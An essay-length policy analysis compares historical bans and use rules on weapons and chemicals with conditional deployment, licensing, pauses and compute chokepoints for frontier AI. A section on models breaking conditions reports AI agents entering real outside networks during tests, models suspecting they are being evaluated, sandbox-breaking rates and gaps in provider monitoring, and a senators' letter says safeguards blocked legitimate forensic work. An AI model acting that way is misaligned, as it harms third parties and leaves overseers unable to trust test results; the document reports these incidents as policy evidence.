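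Clarity is part of the explanation, and whether armies had the weapons is probably another part. Early weapons bans forbade use but let armies keep the weapons, so commanders under pressure still had them available. Later treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons, mines and cluster munitions also forbid production and stockpiling. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that restraint in the world wars might have been easier if armies had started without gas, bombers or submarines. Finland's departure from the Mine Ban Treaty gives this some support. Finland announced in 2025 that it would leave, but plans to start producing mines only in 2028.

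A rule on particular uses is also easier to break by accident than a ban on owning the technology, because people who still have the technology can use it in a forbidden way by mistake. Early in the Second World War, Germany and Britain both tried to avoid bombing each other's cities. In August 1940 German aircraft flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and the Blitz followed.

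The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions seem to contradict the case for simplicity, because their definitions are detailed. A cluster munition releases many small bombs, called submunitions, over an area, and members of the 2008 treaty promise "never under any circumstances" to use one. But the definition leaves out a weapon with fewer than ten explosive submunitions if each weighs more than four kilograms, aims at a single target, and can both destroy and deactivate itself. Australia made sure the definition would not cover an artillery shell it already owned.

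Scharre and Lamberth think the drafters put the exceptions in the small print because a flat prohibition does more to stigmatise a weapon. It may also matter when people apply the definition. Lawyers and purchasing officers can work through it before an army buys anything, whereas a soldier has to apply a rule about fencing under fire. Complexity probably does less harm when a few specialists deal with it in peacetime. The detailed US-Soviet missile treaties had the same advantage, and only two governments needed to agree on them.

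A simple ban can still fail if the people it binds never accepted it. The Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to build or acquire any submarine, even a commercial one. Germany evaded the ban through supposed research and partnerships with foreign navies, and began preparing to rearm.

### Which weapons governments will give up

Two legal scholars have tried to identify the features that make governments willing to restrict a weapon. Watts lists six, and applying them to landmines and submarines shows that they are useful but limited.

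| Criterion | What tends to make regulation easier | Anti-personnel mines | Submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | The weapon neither reaches new targets nor wins wars | Easier, since their value was in doubt | Harder |
| Novelty | The record is mixed | Unclear | Unclear |
| Deployment | Few armed forces rely on it | Harder | Harder by 1930 |
| Medical compatibility | Field hospitals cannot readily treat the wounds | Harder, since they cause ordinary physical trauma | Does not apply |
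| Disruptiveness | It does not upset the balance of power | Easier | Harder, since they threatened British naval supremacy |
| Notoriety | The public finds it repellent | Easier after the campaign | Easier after the *Lusitania* |

The six criteria give the right result for both weapons, though landmines are a close call. Watts concludes that patient lobbying made mines notorious enough to outweigh their wide deployment. Watts also concedes that politics, timing and personalities may matter more than any feature of the weapon. Because the criteria are not weighted, an analyst can make them fit almost any result afterwards.

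Crootof (2015) asks a narrower question, about what makes a ban both pass and work, and finds eight traits:

- The weapon causes unnecessary suffering.
- It is inherently indiscriminate.
- It is ineffective.
- Other means can do the same job.
- The ban is clear and narrow.
- An earlier rule already covers the weapon or a similar one.
- The public is concerned and campaigners are active.
- Enough states are committed, including those that make or use the weapon.

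Crootof tests most of these against counterexamples. Almost everyone agrees that nuclear weapons are indiscriminate, and people have campaigned against them for decades, but the states that have them keep them. Chemical weapons have proved useful in many situations, yet the ban on them is one of the more effective ones. Most failed bans covered weapons that were both very effective and unique in what they could do. Submarines, which had no substitute, fit this pattern.

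The last trait on the list, commitment by states, is close to being the outcome itself, so it predicts a ban well without explaining much. The table provides no test of the trait about earlier rules, because every case in it began with a use rule. Crootof shows that an earlier rule is not decisive. States agreed to stop dropping explosives from balloons, but lost interest in such limits once they had aeroplanes.

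Neither list is much help in predicting whether soldiers will obey. Watts notes that a weapon can be hard to ban but still open to limits on its use, and Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, agrees that states may regulate what they will not prohibit. Submarines are an example. Governments were willing to sign rules on their use, but that did not mean navies would follow those rules in war. The second Crootof article merges the two lists into twelve conditions, and only one of them, that others can identify violations, deals directly with enforcement.

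### Telling a weapon from a civilian product

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how two features of a technology affect whether governments can check compliance with arms control. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell the technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Integration is how widely it has spread through the armed forces and the economy. If the uses are hard to tell apart, governments need closer inspections. If the technology is also highly integrated, those inspections may reveal secrets about much else, so governments refuse to allow them. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control.

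After the First World War, Allied inspectors in Germany had to decide which machines in some 7,000 factories were for general use and which were for making weapons. Many could do both, and the firm Rhein-Metall produced artillery under cover of railway work.

Vaynman and Volpe classify 24 weapons technologies, from airships to cyber weapons. They rate submarines and conventional explosives, including mines, as highly distinguishable. Both are also highly integrated in armed forces, so the theory predicts agreements that avoid intrusive inspection. The submarine rules and the Mine Ban Treaty, which relies mainly on members' own reports, match this prediction. The Red Cross's wish to avoid delay may also explain the mine treaty's light checks.

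The submarine rules collapsed, but they still count as strong support for the theory because it concerns how states design agreements, not whether they keep them. An inspector can easily recognise a mine or a submarine as a weapon, but it is much harder to know whether a distant minefield is still fenced or whether a captain gave warning before firing. A ban on a technology can therefore be much easier to police than a rule on how it is used.

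Vaynman and Volpe give semiconductors as an example of low distinguishability and high integration, but leave them out of the main dataset because they are components rather than weapons. A regulator who tries to find out what an AI chip is calculating faces the difficulty they describe. The American rule of October 2022 avoided it by limiting the chip's performance instead. Distinguishability therefore depends partly on which property a regulator chooses to limit.

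### What nine cases can support

Nine cases are very few for eight features, which could combine in 256 ways even if each were a yes-or-no question. Several features also occur together, so the table cannot separate their effects. The table is more useful for ruling claims out. For example, submarines and CFC aerosols are counterexamples to the idea that broken rules and bans always go together. Comparisons within a case, such as the two kinds of mine or the whaling fleets before and after observers, are better evidence for a positive claim than the table as a whole.

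Selection is a bigger problem for the predictors of a ban than for the predictors of non-compliance, because seven of the nine cases were included because somebody tightened the rule, at least for a time. Substitutes existed in most of them, but substitutes also exist for many dangerous products that nobody has banned. Petrol, for example, has stayed legal under safety rules even where electric cars are on sale. Vaynman and Volpe avoid part of this problem by including technologies whether or not states ever agreed to limit them. But their method covers only weapons and does not measure compliance.

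Critics of bans argue more specifically that states mainly give up weapons they do not need. A historian quoted by Crootof wrote in 1928 that weapons are restricted "in inverse proportion, more or less, to" their effectiveness. If so, bans last longer than use rules because they cover less useful weapons, and a ban on a valuable weapon would collapse as the submarine rules did. Five countries left the Mine Ban Treaty once they felt threatened by Russia, which supports this view.

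Chemical weapons are the best reply to this objection. Scharre and Lamberth point out that even the threat of gas forces soldiers to wear masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and shoot. Most armies have still refrained from using gas. But fear of retaliation explains part of that restraint, since Germany and Syria both used gas against people who could not respond in kind. The objection is therefore partly right. A complete ban is easier to keep than a partial ban on an equally useful technology, but it will not hold indefinitely if the need is strong enough.

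The two types of rule are also less distinct than the table's last column implies, because most bans have exemptions. The treaty on blinding lasers forbids weapons designed to blind people permanently, but it allows lasers that dazzle them temporarily and excuses blindness that is a side effect of other military uses. Crootof argues that many bans exist because they were drafted this narrowly, but warns that exemptions in a ban on autonomous weapons would win over more states while undermining what campaigners want.

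Each exemption is in effect a small use rule, so the features that predict trouble for use rules also predict trouble for exemptions. Under the Montreal Protocol, the tightly limited American exemption for CFC inhalers ended, while far more gas escaped under the open-ended exemption for feedstock than governments had assumed.

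## What the cases imply for conditional deployment of frontier AI

A conditional deployment rule lets people release or use an AI model only if they meet stated conditions. How well it can work depends heavily on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, so the provider can refuse any request, much as a pharmacy can refuse to dispense a drug. Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model and run it without the maker's involvement. After release, the maker can't control how the model is used, just as an asbestos company can't control what people do with a board already installed in a wall.

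### Rules that companies set

AI companies' usage policies generally forbid customers from using their models to build weapons, write malicious software or commit fraud. The companies enforce these policies by training models to refuse some requests, screening others and closing accounts.

Some abilities help both attackers and defenders, so companies have also begun to check who is using them. In February 2026, OpenAI began offering security specialists fuller access to its models' cybersecurity abilities if they proved their identity.

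Capability thresholds bind the developer instead of the customer. A company lists abilities that would make a model dangerous, tests new models for them and promises stronger safeguards if it finds them. Anthropic has one threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for novel ones. In November 2026 it judged that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. Anthropic writes the thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety policy and follow it, but lets them choose much of its content.

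### Laws and government orders

The EU AI Act sorts most AI by its use. It prohibits a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and sets conditions for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit decisions. The companies that supply a high-risk system and the organisations that deploy it must meet these conditions. The Act leaves most other uses unregulated, apart from some disclosure duties.

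A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models, whatever their use. Their makers must document each model and publish a summary of its training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risks. The maker of such a model must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to restrict a model's sale and fine its maker up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

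Few other places have anything similar. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and nineteen countries, none of which has a frontier developer. Their prohibitions concern what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so enforcement begins only after harm occurs. Only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law, and only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

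The US government has relied on voluntary cooperation, backed by powers written for other purposes. An executive order of June 2026 told agencies to design a voluntary system for reviewing powerful models. Developers could give the government access up to 30 days before releasing a model to "trusted partners", according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, quotes a clause ruling out any compulsory licence under that section of the order. Officials have gone further than the order, and did so with Anthropic within weeks.

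### The bills in Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three major bills on frontier AI, but none had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
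|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Revised bill | Announced on 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Developer's main duty before release | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model | Obtain approval | Meet government safety standards |
| Who evaluates | Private verification organisations | Private verification organisations | Government staff inside the company |
| How the government can stop a model | Emergency order | Refuse approval | Block its release or issue an emergency order |
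| Limits on the pace of development | No | No | Yes, if the regulator sets them |

The FRONTIER Act would be a use rule, because a new model would be legal unless officials acted against it. Under the MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service lists as a bill by Senator Adam Schiff, a new model would be illegal until someone approved it. That makes it a ban with exemptions, like the law on a severely restricted chemical.

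The FRONTIER Act's strictest duties would apply to very few companies. The July version, described in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. It would require a developer to hire a verification organisation only if the developer had more than $5 billion in revenue and had spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

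If the verifiers found an imminent risk of catastrophe, such as an incident that could kill 50 people, they would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could then suspend the model for 45 days on preliminary evidence, or for 90 days after a written finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. EPA lost its asbestos ban in 1991 partly because it had to meet a similar burden of justification, though that ban was permanent.

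The SAFE AI Act draft would put the government's own evaluators inside companies. Sara Jacobs, one of its sponsors, argues in a press release that "no industry gets to police itself" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

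A testing requirement can also be weaker than it looks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that makes developers submit models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. CAISI could not block a release, and if testing ran past a deadline, the developer could release the model without waiting for it to finish. The rule's effect would therefore depend on whether CAISI had enough staff to test models in time. Since there are only about five frontier developers, the institute thinks government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

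### Hosted models

The features that predicted trouble in the earlier cases look quite different for the two kinds of model.

| Feature | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Who must keep the conditions | A few providers and their many users | The maker until release, then everyone with a copy |
| Can anyone tell permitted use from forbidden? | The provider sees requests but often not their purpose | Rarely |
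| Are the conditions practicable? | Mostly, though identity is hard to check | Testing before release is; supervision afterwards mostly isn't |
| Does the user bear the harm? | Mostly not | Mostly not |
| Delay before harm shows | Anything from minutes to years | The same |
| Does it last beyond the maker's control? | Not unless someone steals the weights | Yes |
| Chokepoint | Developers and data centres | The maker, until release |
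| Substitute | Open-weight models a few months behind | Hosted models, with conditions attached |

A provider that hosts a model can refuse a request before it causes harm, change the model for every customer at once, and search its records for abuse it missed. Regulators of pesticides and asbestos had nothing comparable.

A provider sees a request but not the reason for it, and a question about a software flaw could come from an attacker or a defender. Five Democratic senators gave an example in a letter published by the Office of Sen. Mark Warner as *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). They wrote that OpenAI models under test broke into another company's network in July 2026, and that the breached company used a Chinese model to investigate because the safeguards on American models blocked too much of the forensic work.

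The senators' letter also describes a government-imposed condition that the provider could not check. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials cited a security concern, which they later described as a narrow way to bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably verify its users' nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. It restored Mythos 5 to selected partners on 26 June, and the department lifted the restrictions four days later.

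The episode shows that a hosted provider can withdraw its product within an afternoon, which no government could have done with landmines or dicamba. But a rule meant to exclude some users became a temporary ban on all of them, because the provider could not tell which users the rule covered.

Identity checks also fail if an approved customer gives someone else access. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in attacks using AI agents since September 2026, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Some of the attackers used illicitly resold access to models. Like the leftover thalidomide tablets in Brazilian homes, resold access can reach people who were never approved for it, but a provider who notices the resale can close the account.

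### Open-weight models

Other attackers described by the British agency used cheap open models, so nobody could cut them off by closing an account. Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that makers of open models often cannot monitor how they are used. People with the weights can also remove the safeguards, often with very little computing power. Like the dicamba label, a licence that forbids misuse therefore relies on scattered users to comply when nobody can watch them.

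The best open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best public closed models by about three months, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, trailed them by about six. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026).

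If these gaps persist, conditions on hosted models alone will keep a new ability from determined rule-breakers for three to seven months. Defenders can use that time to repair weaknesses, and Ball argues that frontier models give governments a preview of what many more people will soon have. But most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, several times as long as the gap.

An American ban on releasing weights would not close the gap either, because it would remove Ergo but leave Kimi, which is ahead of Ergo. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill that would have prohibited any release, including an open-source one, unless the developer took part in government testing. The penalty of at least $1 million a day would deter a company that does business in the United States, but perhaps not a foreign laboratory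 that posts weights online.

The harm so far doesn't show whether such a ban would be worthwhile. The British agency said the recent attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Ball judged in 2025 that the benefits of open frontier models, including those for competition and scientific research, probably outweighed the added risks, but he warned that this could change with more capable models. A government that changed its mind could stop new releases but could not recall models already in circulation.

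### Pressure on companies' own conditions

Anthropic's usage policy barred the US Defense Department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, but the department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, and in late February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic went to court.

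OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours. It said the agreement contained similar limits, but a customer who dislikes one provider's conditions can evidently look for another. Anthropic kept to its condition even though doing so hurt it considerably. The dispute also showed that a government may be both a technology's regulator and one of its most eager users, as it was with submarines.

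Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to stop training more capable models if its safeguards were not ready. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that stopping alone would do little good if less careful competitors carried on. In November the Center for AI Safety, a research and campaign group, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", partly because of this decision. The statement had more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

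Anthropic's argument has some merit, since a company that pauses alone bears the whole burden and gains little safety for anyone. But that was already true in 2023. The company did not break its rule, because it was free to rewrite it, just as Finland and Poland were free to leave the Mine Ban Treaty. A self-imposed condition gives little protection once keeping it becomes burdensome. A law that bound every developer would remove much of the excuse that a company would be pausing alone, at least within one country.

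### When the model does not keep to the conditions

In the earlier cases, people committed every breach of the conditions. An AI agent, which takes a series of actions towards a goal, can break a condition that both its developer and its user are trying to follow.

In July 2026, OpenAI models entered another company's network during an internal evaluation, although nobody had instructed them to. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Staff had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

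Schwab and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, recorded nineteen cases of unsanctioned action across ten evaluation runs. These counts show that the problem is real but not how common it is, because testers deliberately put models in situations likely to provoke it. Human error also contributed to some of the incidents.

Rules on deployment would not have prevented these incidents, because nobody had yet deployed the models for the purpose in question. Such rules do not cover what happens before deployment, much as the 1931 asbestos regulations did not cover exposure outside the factory. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission plans to formally investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, but some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing.

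American legislators have begun to move the controls to an earlier stage. Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add containment language to the FRONTIER Act after the July incident (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). The draft SAFE AI Act would require tests before a company uses a model internally as well as before release. Another bill would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*). A developer could do that on its own servers, but not to a downloaded copy running on someone else's computer.

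A good result in a test before release is weaker evidence of how a model will behave in use if the model behaves better when it detects a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96 percent of cases. The International Whaling Commission had a related problem, because its evidence came from whalers who knew what it wanted to see. Unannounced observation of real work would be better evidence, and a provider that hosts its model can carry it out.

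Provider monitoring has had gaps, though. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, based on three weeks of tests by two outside researchers. When the tests began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error. It now monitors all such runs for its most capable models, the kind of fix that outside inspection can bring about.

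Developers can also improve a model's behaviour, which nobody could do for asbestos. In tests with a deliberately weakened barrier, Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside its permitted area in 39 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.1 percent for Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Part of this improvement may come from the newer model's greater suspicion that it is in a test, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in the real world harder to predict.

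### Regulating uses or developers

People who would regulate only uses point out that fraud, hacking and poisoning are already crimes, whatever tool the criminal uses. A model that helps a chemist can also help a poisoner, so they would punish the poisoner rather than restrict the model. This avoids burdening honest users and small developers, and courts do not have to guess what a model might do. It may also be the most that many countries can manage. Schwab and colleagues describe the analyst Anton Leicht's view that countries with no frontier developers of their own cannot constrain those companies and would do better to govern how people deploy AI.

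Conditional deployment works best where professionals use AI under supervision, as in a hospital, which already answers to inspectors and can lose its licence. It works worst where users are numerous, anonymous or abroad, as the laws on sharing fake nude images showed.

Ball accepts that prosecution should remain the main response to AI-enabled crime but thinks it is not enough. He gives the example of AI agents that commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day. If the law regulated only uses, the police would have to pursue each fraud, while the developer might have no duty to fix the model that made them possible. He also objects to preventive rules on uses, which can burden companies throughout the economy with paperwork without defining responsible use.

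Ball would therefore regulate developers, and apply the rules to the whole company instead of to individual models. Companies now update models almost weekly, and a firm's internal practices can matter as much as any one release. Frontier developers are also few enough for officials to watch.

But he opposes a single government regulator, because doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies all have reasons to slow a competitor, and a central agency would give them one place to lobby. He proposes instead that private bodies, licensed by the government, certify developers who volunteer. In return, certified developers would get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse.

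Asbestos is a reason for caution about that bargain. Lawsuits helped end most American use of asbestos when the federal ban had failed, and Ball's scheme would give up part of that pressure in exchange for certification. The SAFE AI Act draft would instead extend liability. Ball would reply that certification can prevent harm, whereas lawsuits come after it, and for asbestos they came decades late. How well certification does so would depend largely on how demanding the certifiers are, since developers would choose among them.

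### Prohibiting superintelligence or pausing

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental work. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be developed safely, and strong public support for developing it. In 2023 the institute had asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, but no major developer paused.

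The argument for acting early is that governments could not learn from an AI disaster in the way they usually learn from disasters. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, observe that American governments have tended to act after disasters, as when they created the Federal Aviation Administration after a mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956. People could adapt after that collision, but perhaps not after losing control of a system more intelligent than they are. Every case examined earlier fits the usual pattern, since the injuries were terrible but governments still had time to replace a bad rule with a better one.

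Mark and Scher examine a scheme in which developers need approval before training a model, releasing its weights or offering access to it. They think the scheme would probably survive a First Amendment challenge. The amendment's protection of free speech probably covers algorithms but not weights. Congress would have to pass a law to create the scheme, and ordinary rule-making may be too slow for AI. Classifying dangerous research as secret would be harder to defend, because the government might have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

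Some people in the AI industry want the means to slow down without committing to use them. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, they asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to pace automated AI development. The SAFE AI Act draft goes further and would let CAISI limit how fast a company's capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues think this would allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research.

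Opponents of a ban argue that it would forfeit large benefits in medicine, scientific research and the defence of computer networks. The senators who wrote about Anthropic's shutdown also worried that unpredictable restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models. A second objection is that people would break a ban anyway. Ball thinks absolute control over AI development is probably unattainable, even if it were desirable.

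The earlier cases support arguments both for and against banning superintelligence. A complete ban is simpler than a list of permitted uses, and nobody would have to give up a superintelligence they already owned. But nothing marks the point at which a very capable model becomes superintelligent, so negotiators would have to set a numerical threshold and agree on how to measure models against it.

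The bigger obstacle to a ban is that governments have mostly kept bans on things they could replace, and believers in superintelligence think it would have no substitute. The power they expect it to have attracts investors and armies, and also frightens the people who want a ban. Even the landmine ban has lost members, so a ban on something far more useful would probably need much stronger verification.

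The objection that some people would violate a ban is weaker. Factories in China secretly made CFC-11, but the phase-out still eliminated most production. The comparison with AI fails if a single violation could be catastrophic, because the ban's value then depends on whether enforcers can catch the first violator in time.

### Developers and computing power as chokepoints

A third option is to control a chokepoint, which can support either conditions or a ban. Few companies train frontier models, and doing so takes large data centres and thousands of advanced chips. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of which treat chips as the counterpart of uranium and plutonium. The United States already limits exports of advanced chips, but its motive is rivalry as much as safety.

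Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, works through a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Each would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computing, and undeclared runs above that level would be illegal. Data centres would keep tamper-evident records, and a joint body would check them against chip inventories. The agreement would warn each side of what the other was doing but would not stop either from continuing, so it would ask less of both countries than a pause would.

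Inspectors can see a data centre and its power supply, but a closer inspection may reveal secrets. Vaynman and Volpe identified the same difficulty for weapons. Daley describes a loop in which fear of spying leads each government to restrict access, the restrictions leave doubt, and domestic critics use the doubt to demand more access. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, but the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, which needed inspections most.

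If inspectors discover an illegal run only after someone has trained the model and copied it, Daley writes, they have "information, not a warning". This kind of control therefore also has to operate during training, when inspectors can still stop the run.

The countries without chips would also have to accept the arrangement. Hatz describes a study by Boudreaux and colleagues of the 1946 Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues think the later Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from limiting the spread of weapons. A group of countries that rationed computing power would probably meet the same suspicion. The Montreal Protocol partly overcame such suspicion by giving poorer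 countries more time to comply.

Computing power is also a less reliable measure of danger than tonnage is for CFCs, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimated the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. Models can also gain abilities by computing for longer when they answer a question, which a limit on training does not cover.

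The threshold in the July version of the FRONTIER Act may already be too high. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. The bill would let officials raise the threshold by rule, but its summary mentions no power to lower it.
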